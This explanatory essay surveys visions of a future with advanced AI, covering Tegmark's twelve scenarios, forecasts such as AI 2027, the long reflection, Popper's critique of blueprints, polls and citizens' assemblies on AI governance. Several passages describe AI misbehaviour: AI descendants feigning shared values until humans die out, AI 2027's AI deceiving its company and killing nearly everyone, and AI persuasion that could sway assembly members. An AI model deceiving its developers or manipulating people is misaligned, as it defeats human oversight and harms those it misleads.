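Few people have described a good future with advanced AI, even among those building the technology. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill complains that companies want to build AGI but have no account of a good society shared with trillions of more capable AI beings. He doesn't have one either. If those beings serve people and their welfare matters morally, the society looks close to a dystopia, but if they have equal rights, their numbers leave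 people with no political power. *Positive visions for AI* adds that hopeful visions have shrunk as AI has come nearer, partly because people who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it, and partly because people who work on policy don't want to sound like science fiction.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

*Life 3.0* describes twelve futures that might follow the race to build AGI. Some include cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, and *uploads*, people whose minds run as software.

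| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Who is in control | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | No single ruler; property rights are the only law | They live alongside far richer machines |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | One AI, openly | They live in comfort under strict rules and constant surveillance |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | They abolish property and share a guaranteed income |
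| Gatekeeper | Yes | Mostly humans, but an AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence | They have helpful robots, but technology stops advancing |
| Protector god | Yes | An AI that hides its power | They feel in control, and many doubt that the AI exists |
| Enslaved god | Yes, in confinement | The people who confine it | Their fate depends on those people |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI | The AI kills them all |
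| Descendants | Yes | AI | They die out gradually, proud of the AIs that replace them |
| Zookeeper | Yes | AI | The AI keeps some of them, who lament their fate |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | They live under a permanent ban on some AI research |
| Reversion | No | Humans | They return to simple farming and forget modern technology |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | They wipe themselves out by other means, such as nuclear war |

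Every scenario has a flaw, including those with attractive names. In the libertarian utopia, someone could legally buy an uploaded copy of an enemy's mind and torture it. The utopia also might not last, since the machines would not need people and would have no obvious reason to keep respecting their property. The enslaved god scenario needs wise human controllers for thousands of years, and Tegmark can think of only one organisation, the Catholic Church, that has survived for even two thousand. The descendants scenario differs from the conquerors scenario only in how the last human generations feel, though its name sounds much kinder. Its lovable robot children could also be pretending to share their human parents' values until the parents are dead.

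Tegmark leaves the status quo off the list because he doesn't think it can last. If the chance of accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, which he considers optimistic, the chance of at least one such war within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%.

When Tegmark asked friends and colleagues which future they preferred, he found no consensus, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it too. He concludes that the conversation should continue. One could also conclude that if his friends and colleagues can't agree on a future, humanity won't either.

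Tegmark's list of twelve futures has gaps. *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, includes a world where progress in AI soon fizzles out and another where AI changes a great deal but civilisation stays recognisable. Tegmark's list omits the second, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Another missing option is for ordinary governments to agree not to build superintelligence. The only scenario in the table where humans ban it is a police state. Tegmark argued in 2017 that only global totalitarianism could make the world give up a transformative technology, because any country that kept it would overtake the rest. Yet in October 2025 his institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He may well have been right to change his mind, but anyone choosing from his 2017 list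 would not have seen the option he now prefers.

#### The readers' survey

The book came with an online survey that anyone could take. The survey asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred (Tegmark, 2017, *Superintelligence survey*). At one count, 14,866 people had answered.

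The respondents chose themselves, so even this large number of them doesn't represent any public. Suppose 10% of a population wants superintelligence, and those people are nine times as likely as the rest to fill in a survey about it. Half the answers will then be in favour. With nearly 15,000 answers, the usual margin of error would be less than one percentage point, but the result would be wrong by forty. Collecting more answers the same way would not correct this error. A national survey of 2,000 adults, such as the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), is far better evidence of what a public thinks.

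Respondents may also have known little about what they were choosing. The survey page directed them to a cheat sheet, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which describes each future in a sentence or two. Its entry for the libertarian utopia describes peaceful coexistence "thanks to property rights" but doesn't mention the torture.

### Other ways to picture the future

Tegmark's scenarios are end states, with little about how to reach them. Other methods start somewhere else and produce something different.

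| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed forecast | Trends, models and expert judgement | A dated story of what is likely to happen |
| Worldbuilding | A future year and some rules about what it is like | A history of how the world got there, and stories of life in it |
| Pathways | A decision about which kind of AI to build | A route for each kind, with its costs |
| Backcasting | A future that people want | Steps towards it, ending with what to do now |

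The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They drew on trends in computing power and AI ability, about 25 role-playing exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Along the way, the company finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and returns to systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend either ending.

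A forecast with dates can turn out wrong, so its authors can learn from it. Kokotajlo's central estimate was later than 2027 even when the story appeared. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of programming several years later than its old model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Nobody can correct the zookeeper scenario this way. But detail makes a story less likely even as it makes it more convincing. If a story depends on ten independent events, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

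*Worldbuilding* comes from fiction. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 in prizes for hopeful visions of the year 2045. Entrants had to supply a year-by-year timeline, short stories about daily life, and answers to questions about how their world worked. Working at this level of detail forces people to consider things that a one-line scenario leaves out, such as what a nurse does all day or who settles disputes. The rules required entrants to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and that the world was not a dystopia. Entrants working out how to live with AGI therefore couldn't conclude that building it had been a mistake.

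The AI Pathways project drops that assumption. In it, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, sketches two routes to 2035 that keep people in charge. On the first, developers build *tool AI*, which helps with particular tasks but doesn't act as an independent agent. This gives up some of what a capable agent could do. On the second, many groups develop AI separately and put defensive technology first. This makes it harder for anyone to seize power, but also harder to stop someone reckless.

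In *backcasting*, which the Canadian energy researcher John Robinson named in 1982, people choose a future and reason backwards from it. Suppose they want a world in 2045 where no single group can take control of superintelligence:

1. By 2040, outsiders must be able to check who is training the most powerful systems.
2. That requires a treaty by 2035 that lets inspectors into data centres.
3. Countries will sign such a treaty only if inspections don't expose their secrets, so engineers need to have suitable monitoring equipment ready by 2030.
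4. Someone therefore has to pay for research on that equipment now.

A plan made by backcasting is more useful to a government than a picture of 2045, because it ends with an item to put in the budget. But it is fragile, because each step depends on a claim about cause and effect that could be wrong, and the whole timetable fails if superintelligence arrives in 2032. Planners would do better to take their dates from a forecast and their steps from backcasting than to rely on either alone.

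### Leaving the end state open

Some philosophers think it is too early to choose humanity's final state. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then do anything irreversible on a large scale. He calls the second stage the *long reflection*. It might last for centuries, while most people went on with their ordinary lives.

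The economist Robin Hanson called this a crazy bad idea in 2021, because someone would need power over every group on Earth to stop any of them from acting before the reflection ended, and might never agree that it was over. MacAskill, who also favours a long reflection, accepts that the world is unlikely to get one and treats it as an ideal to move towards. In the interview he adds that people may find out what is right and not care. Information about the suffering of farmed animals, for example, is easy to find, but most people prefer not to look.

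*Better Futures*, a series of essays that MacAskill and the research group Forethought published in 2025, makes the case for this effort. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the surviving society achieves only 10% of the value it could have, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving society as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

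Moorhouse and MacAskill defend low figures such as the 10%, even for a rich and peaceful civilisation, by arguing that a society's value may depend on many factors that multiply rather than add. If a society gets each of ten equally weighted factors 80% right, it achieves 80% of its potential value if the factors add, but only 0.8^10, or about 11%, if they multiply. A future might be free and prosperous for every human and still lose most of its value because it mistreats digital minds that outnumber humans a thousand to one.

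Whether value works like this is a moral question that measurement cannot answer. On many ordinary views, a world where everyone has a long and happy life is already close to the best possible, even if people never settle other stars. The example of digital minds is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that they can suffer and that many of them exist.

MacAskill suggests aiming for *viatopia*, a state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, people with different moral views can all flourish, many possible futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Tegmark's student could answer similarly. She might not know where she wants to be in ten years, but she could learn mathematics, look after her health and avoid debt, because these would help in almost any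 career.

Viatopia requires people to agree on much less than Tegmark's scenarios do, and some steps towards it are fairly concrete. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely distributed, and building communication tools that are hard for a dictatorship to censor. The first suggestion assumes that whoever trains the advisers doesn't want the power for themselves.

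### Popper's case against blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that planning for an ideal society tends to end in tyranny. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted the *utopian engineer*, who first settles on an ideal society and then rebuilds everything to match, with the *piecemeal engineer*, who looks for the worst evils of the present, tries to remove them one at a time, and watches for unwanted results.

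Popper gave several reasons for preferring the second approach:

- Reason alone cannot show which ideal is the right one, so people with different ideals will end up settling the matter by force.
- Rebuilding a whole society requires a few people to hold great power, and they will dismiss complaints as obstruction. They then lose the information they need to correct their mistakes.
- The work takes so long that people's ideals change before it is finished.
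- When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

He also thought that people agree more easily about evils, such as hunger and war, than about the ideal life. Tegmark's conversations support this. His friends argued about every utopia, while most people he knows recoil at human extinction, though he mentions some who are so angry about how people treat other living things that they would welcome humanity's replacement.

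Popper recommends planning around what people fear, which Tegmark, in his career advice, considers a terrible way to plan. But the student Tegmark advises is choosing only for herself, and nobody has to give up a different dream so that she can become an engineer. Popper's advice looks better for a society.

Tegmark can reply that he offers scenarios for people to discuss, not a plan they must obey. That is a fair answer while people are only discussing them. It becomes weaker when someone proposes to carry one out, because several of the scenarios need a single power to enforce the plan on everybody. The long reflection may also need such a power, despite its modest aims.

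A better reply is that Popper's piecemeal engineering, like Wildavsky's trial and error, works only if people can correct their errors, so it offers no help after an irrecoverable failure. Popper's objections also apply to AI companies at least as strongly as to Tegmark. A few people are trying to build something that would change the whole of society at once, perhaps permanently, to fit an ideal that nobody else has agreed to, and a piecemeal engineer would not start that way. Viatopia comes closest to satisfying both Popper and Tegmark, because it is a goal that consists largely of being able to change course.

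### Whose picture it is

Most pictures of life with advanced AI come from a few well-connected people. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analyse these pictures as *sociotechnical imaginaries*, Sheila Jasanoff's term for collective visions of a desirable future that institutions have taken up. They compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears extinction and wants international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks technology can solve every material problem and regulation obstructs it. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that visions like these make extreme policies look like the only ones available. They also say that Tegmark and Bostrom regard AGI as unavoidable and want experts to govern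 it, at the expense of democratic discussion.

That is unfair to *Life 3.0*, in which Max Tegmark calls it a mistake to treat the future as predestined and asks readers to choose. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied one text from each camp, and his was not among them. But Tegmark, a physicist, chose and named the twelve futures himself, so readers vote on options they had no part in writing. The names may also influence the vote, since a scenario called "1984" is unlikely to attract much support.

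The obvious remedy is to have more people describe the futures. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, held a workshop where participants imagined desirable futures together, then turned them into actions and a list of research projects. Most interestingly, moving from aspirations to actions revealed that the participants meant different things by openness. They disagreed about whether it was good in itself or only a means to an end, and whether it should be compulsory or depend on the circumstances. A vision that everyone supports may hide such disagreements until someone has to write the rules. The participants came from many sectors and disciplines, but they were leaders in their fields, so the workshop did not reach the general public.

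### Fixing today's values in place

A future that everyone today agreed on could still be bad. Tegmark quotes Aristotle, who thought that some people were marked out for slavery from birth. The Asilomar principles recommend that superintelligence serve widely shared ideals, but if the citizens of ancient Athens had built one to serve theirs, it would probably have preserved slavery. People today have no reason to think they are the first generation without a comparable blind spot.

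In the past, such mistakes faded as their defenders died. If each generation keeps 90% of its parents' rules, only 12% of the original rules survive after twenty generations, or about 500 years. In the interview, MacAskill argues that AGI could nearly eliminate this loss, because a machine can hold an exact statement of its goals, keep many copies and correct errors. If each generation kept 99.99% of the rules, nearly all would survive after 500 years, and 96% after ten thousand.

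If people refuse to choose and the law keeps treating AI systems as software, the systems' owners will grow rich and powerful under that rule, and anyone who later finds that the systems can suffer will have to defeat the owners to change it. MacAskill suggests a law on digital beings that expires after twenty years, so that people have to decide again from scratch. That would work only if the owners couldn't renew the law, and twenty years of free labour would give them a strong incentive to try.

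## Asking the public

The American writer Alvin Toffler wanted the public to choose its own future almost half a century before Tegmark did. In *Future Shock* (1970), he argued that technology was changing society faster than people could adapt, and that electoral politics and expert planning were both too short-term. His remedy, *anticipatory democracy*, was to ask people what kind of world they wanted in ten, twenty or thirty years. Every nation, city and neighbourhood would hold an assembly on the future. Technical staff would work out what each goal would cost, so that members could agree on priorities instead of just listing wishes.

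Several American states tried something similar. In 1970 Hawaii held a conference on the year 2000, and Iowa and Washington State followed with their own programmes. Thousands of people took part in Washington's, but it depended on Governor Dan Evans, who left office in 1977. A Danish version had more effect. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, had a panel of ordinary citizens question experts about gene technology. Parliament then excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a research programme it was about to fund. The Danes had asked a much narrower question than Toffler's, when parliament had a decision to make.

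### What polls can measure

A poll is the cheapest way to consult the public. If pollsters choose people at random, the margin of error is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number who answer. With 2,000 answers, the result will usually be within 2 or 3 percentage points of what it would be if everyone in the country answered, however large the country is.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, who read short explanations of expert-level and superhuman AI and answered questions about them between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Slow, heavily regulated development appealed to 73%, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly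 as possible. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards anyway.

The institute organised the call for a ban on superintelligence and campaigns for much the same policy that most people chose. Comparing its figures with those of pollsters who have no such campaign is a fair check. Hendrix (2026) collected five such polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

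| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What people agreed with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | Mid-September | Companies should stop or slow AI development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | Late September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
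| AP-NORC | Late September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The institute's 64% is in the middle of this range, so its views don't seem to have distorted that figure much, although none of the five polls asked specifically about superhuman AI. The 5% is more misleading. The institute presents it as support for the status quo, which it describes as fast and unregulated. When CBS asked about the current pace without that description, 37% wanted to keep it.

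The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart but differ by 22 points, several times more than chance would explain. The wording probably accounts for most of the gap. Quinnipiac's options to stop and to slow down both included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason to choose them, while CBS asked only about speed. In Quinnipiac's poll 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's.

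People will also give opinions on things they have never thought about. In an experiment in the late 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it. Many people have thought about AI, but few have had reason to consider how a licensing system for it would work.

People answering polls don't have to reconcile their answers either. In the institute's survey, 64% also wanted an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI. Since 73% wanted slow development, at least 37% must have supported both. A pause followed by slow development would satisfy them, but a government that could pass only one of the two wouldn't know which they preferred. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) concludes that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. Polls are good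 evidence that most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, but they don't reliably show which law people would support once they knew its drawbacks.

### When every future loses to another

Even people who know exactly what they want may have no collective preference. Suppose a country consists of three groups of equal size and must choose among a ban on superintelligence, slow development under strict rules, and fast development.

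| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about safety | Ban | Slow | Fast |
| Cautiously hopeful | Slow | Fast | Ban |
| Worried about monopoly | Fast | Ban | Slow |

The third group ranks the options this way because its members want the benefits of AI soon but think strict rules would leave a few large companies in control of it. They would rather nobody had superintelligence than have those companies control it.

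Two of the three groups prefer a ban to slow development, two prefer slow development to fast, and two prefer fast development to a ban. Whichever option the country picks, two-thirds of its people would rather have a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Anyone who controls the order of voting can exploit a cycle. If people first choose between a ban and slow development, the ban wins but then loses to fast development. If they first choose between slow and fast development, slow development wins but then loses to the ban. Whichever option the organisers hold back until the final vote always wins.

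If everyone ranked three options at random, a large electorate would have a cycle about 9% of the time. With ten options, no option would beat all the others about 49% of the time, and Tegmark offered his readers twelve. Real preferences follow patterns, so cycles are probably less common than this.

Discussion can remove a cycle without making everyone agree. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a cycle cannot occur if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. A ban, slow development and fast development can be lined up from least AI to most. The third group doesn't meet this condition because it prefers both ends to the middle. If discussion convinced its members that the rules could exempt small companies, as New York's law does, they would put slow development second. Slow development would then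 beat each of the other options by two to one, although every group would keep its favourite.

There is some evidence that discussion makes people's rankings more likely to fit a common line. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found this in 2013 when they compared rankings before and after organised discussions on several public issues. The effect was strongest on issues that had received little public attention. But discussion can also raise a second question, such as who gets the profits from AI, and then a single line may no longer describe people's disagreement.

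### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* brings together people chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *Impact Report 2025*, from a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, British Columbia held the first modern one in 2004, and more than 700 have followed. A typical assembly has five stages:

1. **Selection.** The organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who volunteer, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region, education and so on.
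2. **Briefing.** Members hear from experts and campaigners with different views, and question them.
3. **Discussion.** They talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator who makes sure that a few confident people don't do all the talking.
4. **Recommendation.** They draft proposals and vote on them.
5. **Official response.** The authority that called the assembly announces what it will do about each proposal, and why.

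Choosing assembly members by lot has two purposes. One is what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called *descriptive representation*, which *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* explains as representing the public through a smaller body that resembles it. The other is to change members' incentives. In Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies*, DemocracyNext founder Claudia Chwalisz points out that members don't run for election, so they have no campaign to pay for and less reason to listen to lobbyists.

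The last stage causes the most trouble. In France, 150 people met over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals on climate policy. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, says that more than 60% are now in force. In 2021, however, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. These can both be true, because a proposal that the government weakened can count as either a success or a failure.

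Some governments let the whole electorate decide. Irish voters legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 after citizens had deliberated and recommended both. But proposals that citizens have spent months on don't always win enough votes. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, and British Columbia's plan for a new voting system won 58% in a referendum that required 60%.

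DemocracyNext's *New Paper* says these processes reduce polarisation and build trust, but are slow, expensive and hard to expand. Youngs (2026), in *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies*, observes that nearly every major European city now holds some form of organised deliberation, while measures of the health of democracy have stagnated or fallen in many countries. This suggests that assemblies haven't done much to solve larger political problems, though democracy might have declined further without them.

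### What people have decided about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab measures how discussion affects people's opinions. In its *deliberative polls*, randomly selected people answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the same survey again. In a 2019 poll of more than 500 American voters, support among Republicans for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Opinions changed far less in a comparison group that did not take part.

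The lab has since applied the method to AI. It ran forums for Meta in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that sound human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes the lab's more recent public deliberation on AI agents as part of a programme that also includes a group of companies.

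In 2019, British regulators asked two juries of 18 people, in Coventry and Manchester, whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. Each jury spent five days on the question. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important in hiring and criminal justice, where people may want to challenge a decision or do better next time. The following year, Britain's data protection regulator used the findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

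The clearest case of a deliberation on AI affecting the law comes from Taiwan. In 2024 criminals were using AI to make fake advertisements in which famous people appeared to recommend investments. Audrey Tang, then the digital affairs minister, had worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, to introduce online forums called *alignment assemblies* in 2023, according to Time's *Audrey Tang*. Tang says the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and chose 447 people to match the population. They met online in about 45 rooms of ten, and each idea had to win over the others in the room before it went further. AI tools could help run the discussion but not take part, and a Taiwanese language model combined the results into one package.

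85% of the members agreed to the package, and the rest said they could live with it. Tang adds that several parties backed it in parliament and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Parliament had in the meantime passed a law requiring platforms to check who was advertising, which probably caused the drop. The assembly helped by showing politicians that the public would accept such a law in a country that values free speech online.

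These figures come from the minister who called the assembly, and an 85% vote doesn't show how many minds the discussion changed. The sample was also drawn from volunteers, a weakness common to most assemblies. Thousands of people volunteered, but they were at most a few per cent of those who received the message. Organisers can match volunteers to the population by age and region, but not by how much they care about online fraud.

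#### Experiments by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on one another's suggestions. Researchers then trained a model on the principles with the widest support. About half of the ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution, the document of principles it used to train its models. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one.

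The experiment did not become regular practice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with input from outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI also funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people from dozens of countries periodically answer questions about AI and rate one another's answers. The dialogues include many countries that the American polls leave out. But the participants don't meet, so the dialogues are closer to a detailed survey than to an assembly.

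Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies, describes the coalition's submission to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. The submission warned that governing AI without the people it affects would lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. In September the coalition was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for assemblies, so it does not yet provide results from public deliberation.

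### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious plan concerns how fast anyone should build the most advanced AI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access to its systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, doubt that this is enough, because each company and government fears that others will race ahead if it slows down. They think a slowdown needs a way to check that everyone is keeping to it and a witness whom all sides believe.

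The promised evaluators help with the first. But AI companies would hire them and set the risk limits they apply, so the evaluators' reports could not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading companies and national governments. Beijing would have as little reason to trust a panel appointed by Washington as one paid for by OpenAI, and Washington would have the same doubts about a panel appointed by Beijing.

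A globally representative assembly would be unlike any existing body that governs AI. If organisers chose 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 175 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. American officials might object to getting only 4% of the seats when their country has most of the leading AI companies. In China, organisers would need the government's permission to invite anyone, so it would be hard to show that members were free to disagree with the government.

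*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global citizens' assembly to work alongside local ones. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a permanent global assembly was already being set up, starting with climate change. An earlier global assembly brought together about 100 people for the 2021 climate talks, but its declaration had little visible effect on the talks.

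In an August 2026 essay, Landemore says more about what powers a global process might have. She would like it to produce a constitution for AI, working in three tiers. In the first, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users worldwide what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. This could yield a draft within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft online. In the third, national assemblies and referendums would lead up to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

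No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades although many signatories violate it. She adds that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. That would be a real penalty, but only the governments and companies that control the chips could impose it, and the assembly was supposed to be independent of them.

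An assembly also seems better suited to setting a limit than to checking whether anyone has broken it. Lay members can't inspect a data centre, so they would have to rely on evaluators, and a Chinese official who distrusts the evaluators has little reason to trust the assembly's findings. But the same official might well accept a thousand people from around the world as a fairer judge than Anthropic of how much risk humanity should take.

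### Whether the public can choose well

Condorcet gave an argument for trusting large groups. If each of 101 people has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With a 45% chance each, that falls to about 16%. Adding people therefore helps only when they tend to be right and don't all make the same mistake.

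Landemore's version of the argument relies less on the number of people than on their variety, since people with different backgrounds notice different things. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that this advantage shrinks as problems grow larger and more complicated. The public seems to have its own doubts. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations, followed closely by government agencies.

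The British juries suggest a sensible division of labour between experts and the public. Experts told the jurors how a neural network works and how accurate it might become, and the jurors decided when an explanation was worth a loss of accuracy. Similarly, an assembly could say how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept in exchange for curing diseases sooner, but it couldn't work out how large the risk is. Even when experts disagree as widely as LeCun and Tegmark do, the assembly could decide who should bear the burden of proof, and for which claims.

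#### Who writes the question

Condorcet's calculation assumes that assembly members judge independently, but they all hear the same briefing. If the briefing is misleading, most members may make the same mistake, and a large majority will make that mistake look more convincing. Many assemblies have an advisory board of people with opposing views approve the briefing material, which helps as long as the organisers don't choose the board to suit themselves.

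Whoever chooses the question has even more power. Meta asked its forums how chatbots should treat users, not whether it should build more capable ones. Cheng and colleagues assume that AI agents will become more autonomous and ask how to make this safe and trustworthy. These questions are reasonable, but people who are asked only these never get to choose between different futures for AI. One remedy, among the options in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is an expert body with its own budget that commissions deliberations on AI. Another is to let members add their own questions.

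Power also affects the discussions themselves. Anthis and colleagues cite critics who found that real discussions favour people with more status and information. Even when facilitators make sure everyone speaks, some people will still be more persuasive than others.

#### Speed and force

An assembly usually takes months. The European Union's latest citizens' panel, whose topics included AI, brought about 150 people together three times over three months and ended in November 2026 with 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). That process would be too slow to repeat before every new model.

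*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that instead of deciding individual cases, an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, then meet again afterwards to judge whether officials kept to them. For example, an assembly could decide beforehand whether a government may order a company to shut down a model that hospitals use, so that officials could act within minutes. Tang says that Taiwan now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk, which also saves time because organisers don't have to design a new process for every problem.

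Most citizens' assemblies can only advise. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out levels for judging how democratic a decision process is, so that a company can't claim to have handed over power when it has only asked for suggestions. In October 2026 DemocracyNext urged the European Union to give legal force to a global citizens' assembly on AI.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies binding power. The public is supposed to obey an assembly because its members resemble the public, but deliberation changes their opinions, as intended, so by the time they vote they no longer think as the public does. Someone who disagrees with their conclusion has no more reason to submit to it than to a panel of experts. Lafont would instead use assemblies to inform public debate. Holding a referendum after an assembly, as Ireland has done, largely answers her objection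 within one country, but no existing institution could hold a global one.

#### Persuasion by AI

AI itself may make deliberation less trustworthy. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

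A small assembly is an attractive target for this kind of persuasion. Winning over just 15 of 150 members would turn an even split into a 60% majority, whereas a national referendum might require persuading millions. Members go home between sessions, and many will ask a chatbot about what they have heard. If the subject is the pace of AI, the company that makes the chatbot has a great deal at stake. The chatbot's answers could favour one side even if the company intended no manipulation.

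Assembly members also have some protection that ordinary voters lack, because they hear opposing witnesses and have to justify their views to people who have heard the same evidence. Taiwan's rule that AI may only help to run the discussion is easy to enforce in a room but much harder on members' phones.

Even an AI that only summarises can affect the result. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found that the models often gave more extreme answers than the average person. Some were more secular or individualist than any society in the comparison. A global consultation that relied on such models might present the outlook of a narrow group as the will of humanity. Landemore suggests reporting results by region and having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements. But similar models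 may share a bias, and people can correct it only if someone compares the summary with what participants said. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI's role in deliberation.

#### Agents in place of people

An AI agent could also take part on a person's behalf, interviewing them about their views and then arguing for those views in more discussions than the person would have time to attend. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with 746 people who had to divide a budget among priorities for AI safety. Each person tried three methods: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

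Most people preferred to take part in person, and they liked sending an agent better than relying on the single AI. On average, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. That is a good result for a method that takes so little time. But people who joined the discussion changed their views more than those who sent an agent, so an agent provides less of the learning that makes an assembly different from a poll. Those who took part in person each talked with four AI agents playing other members of the public, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a discussion among people.

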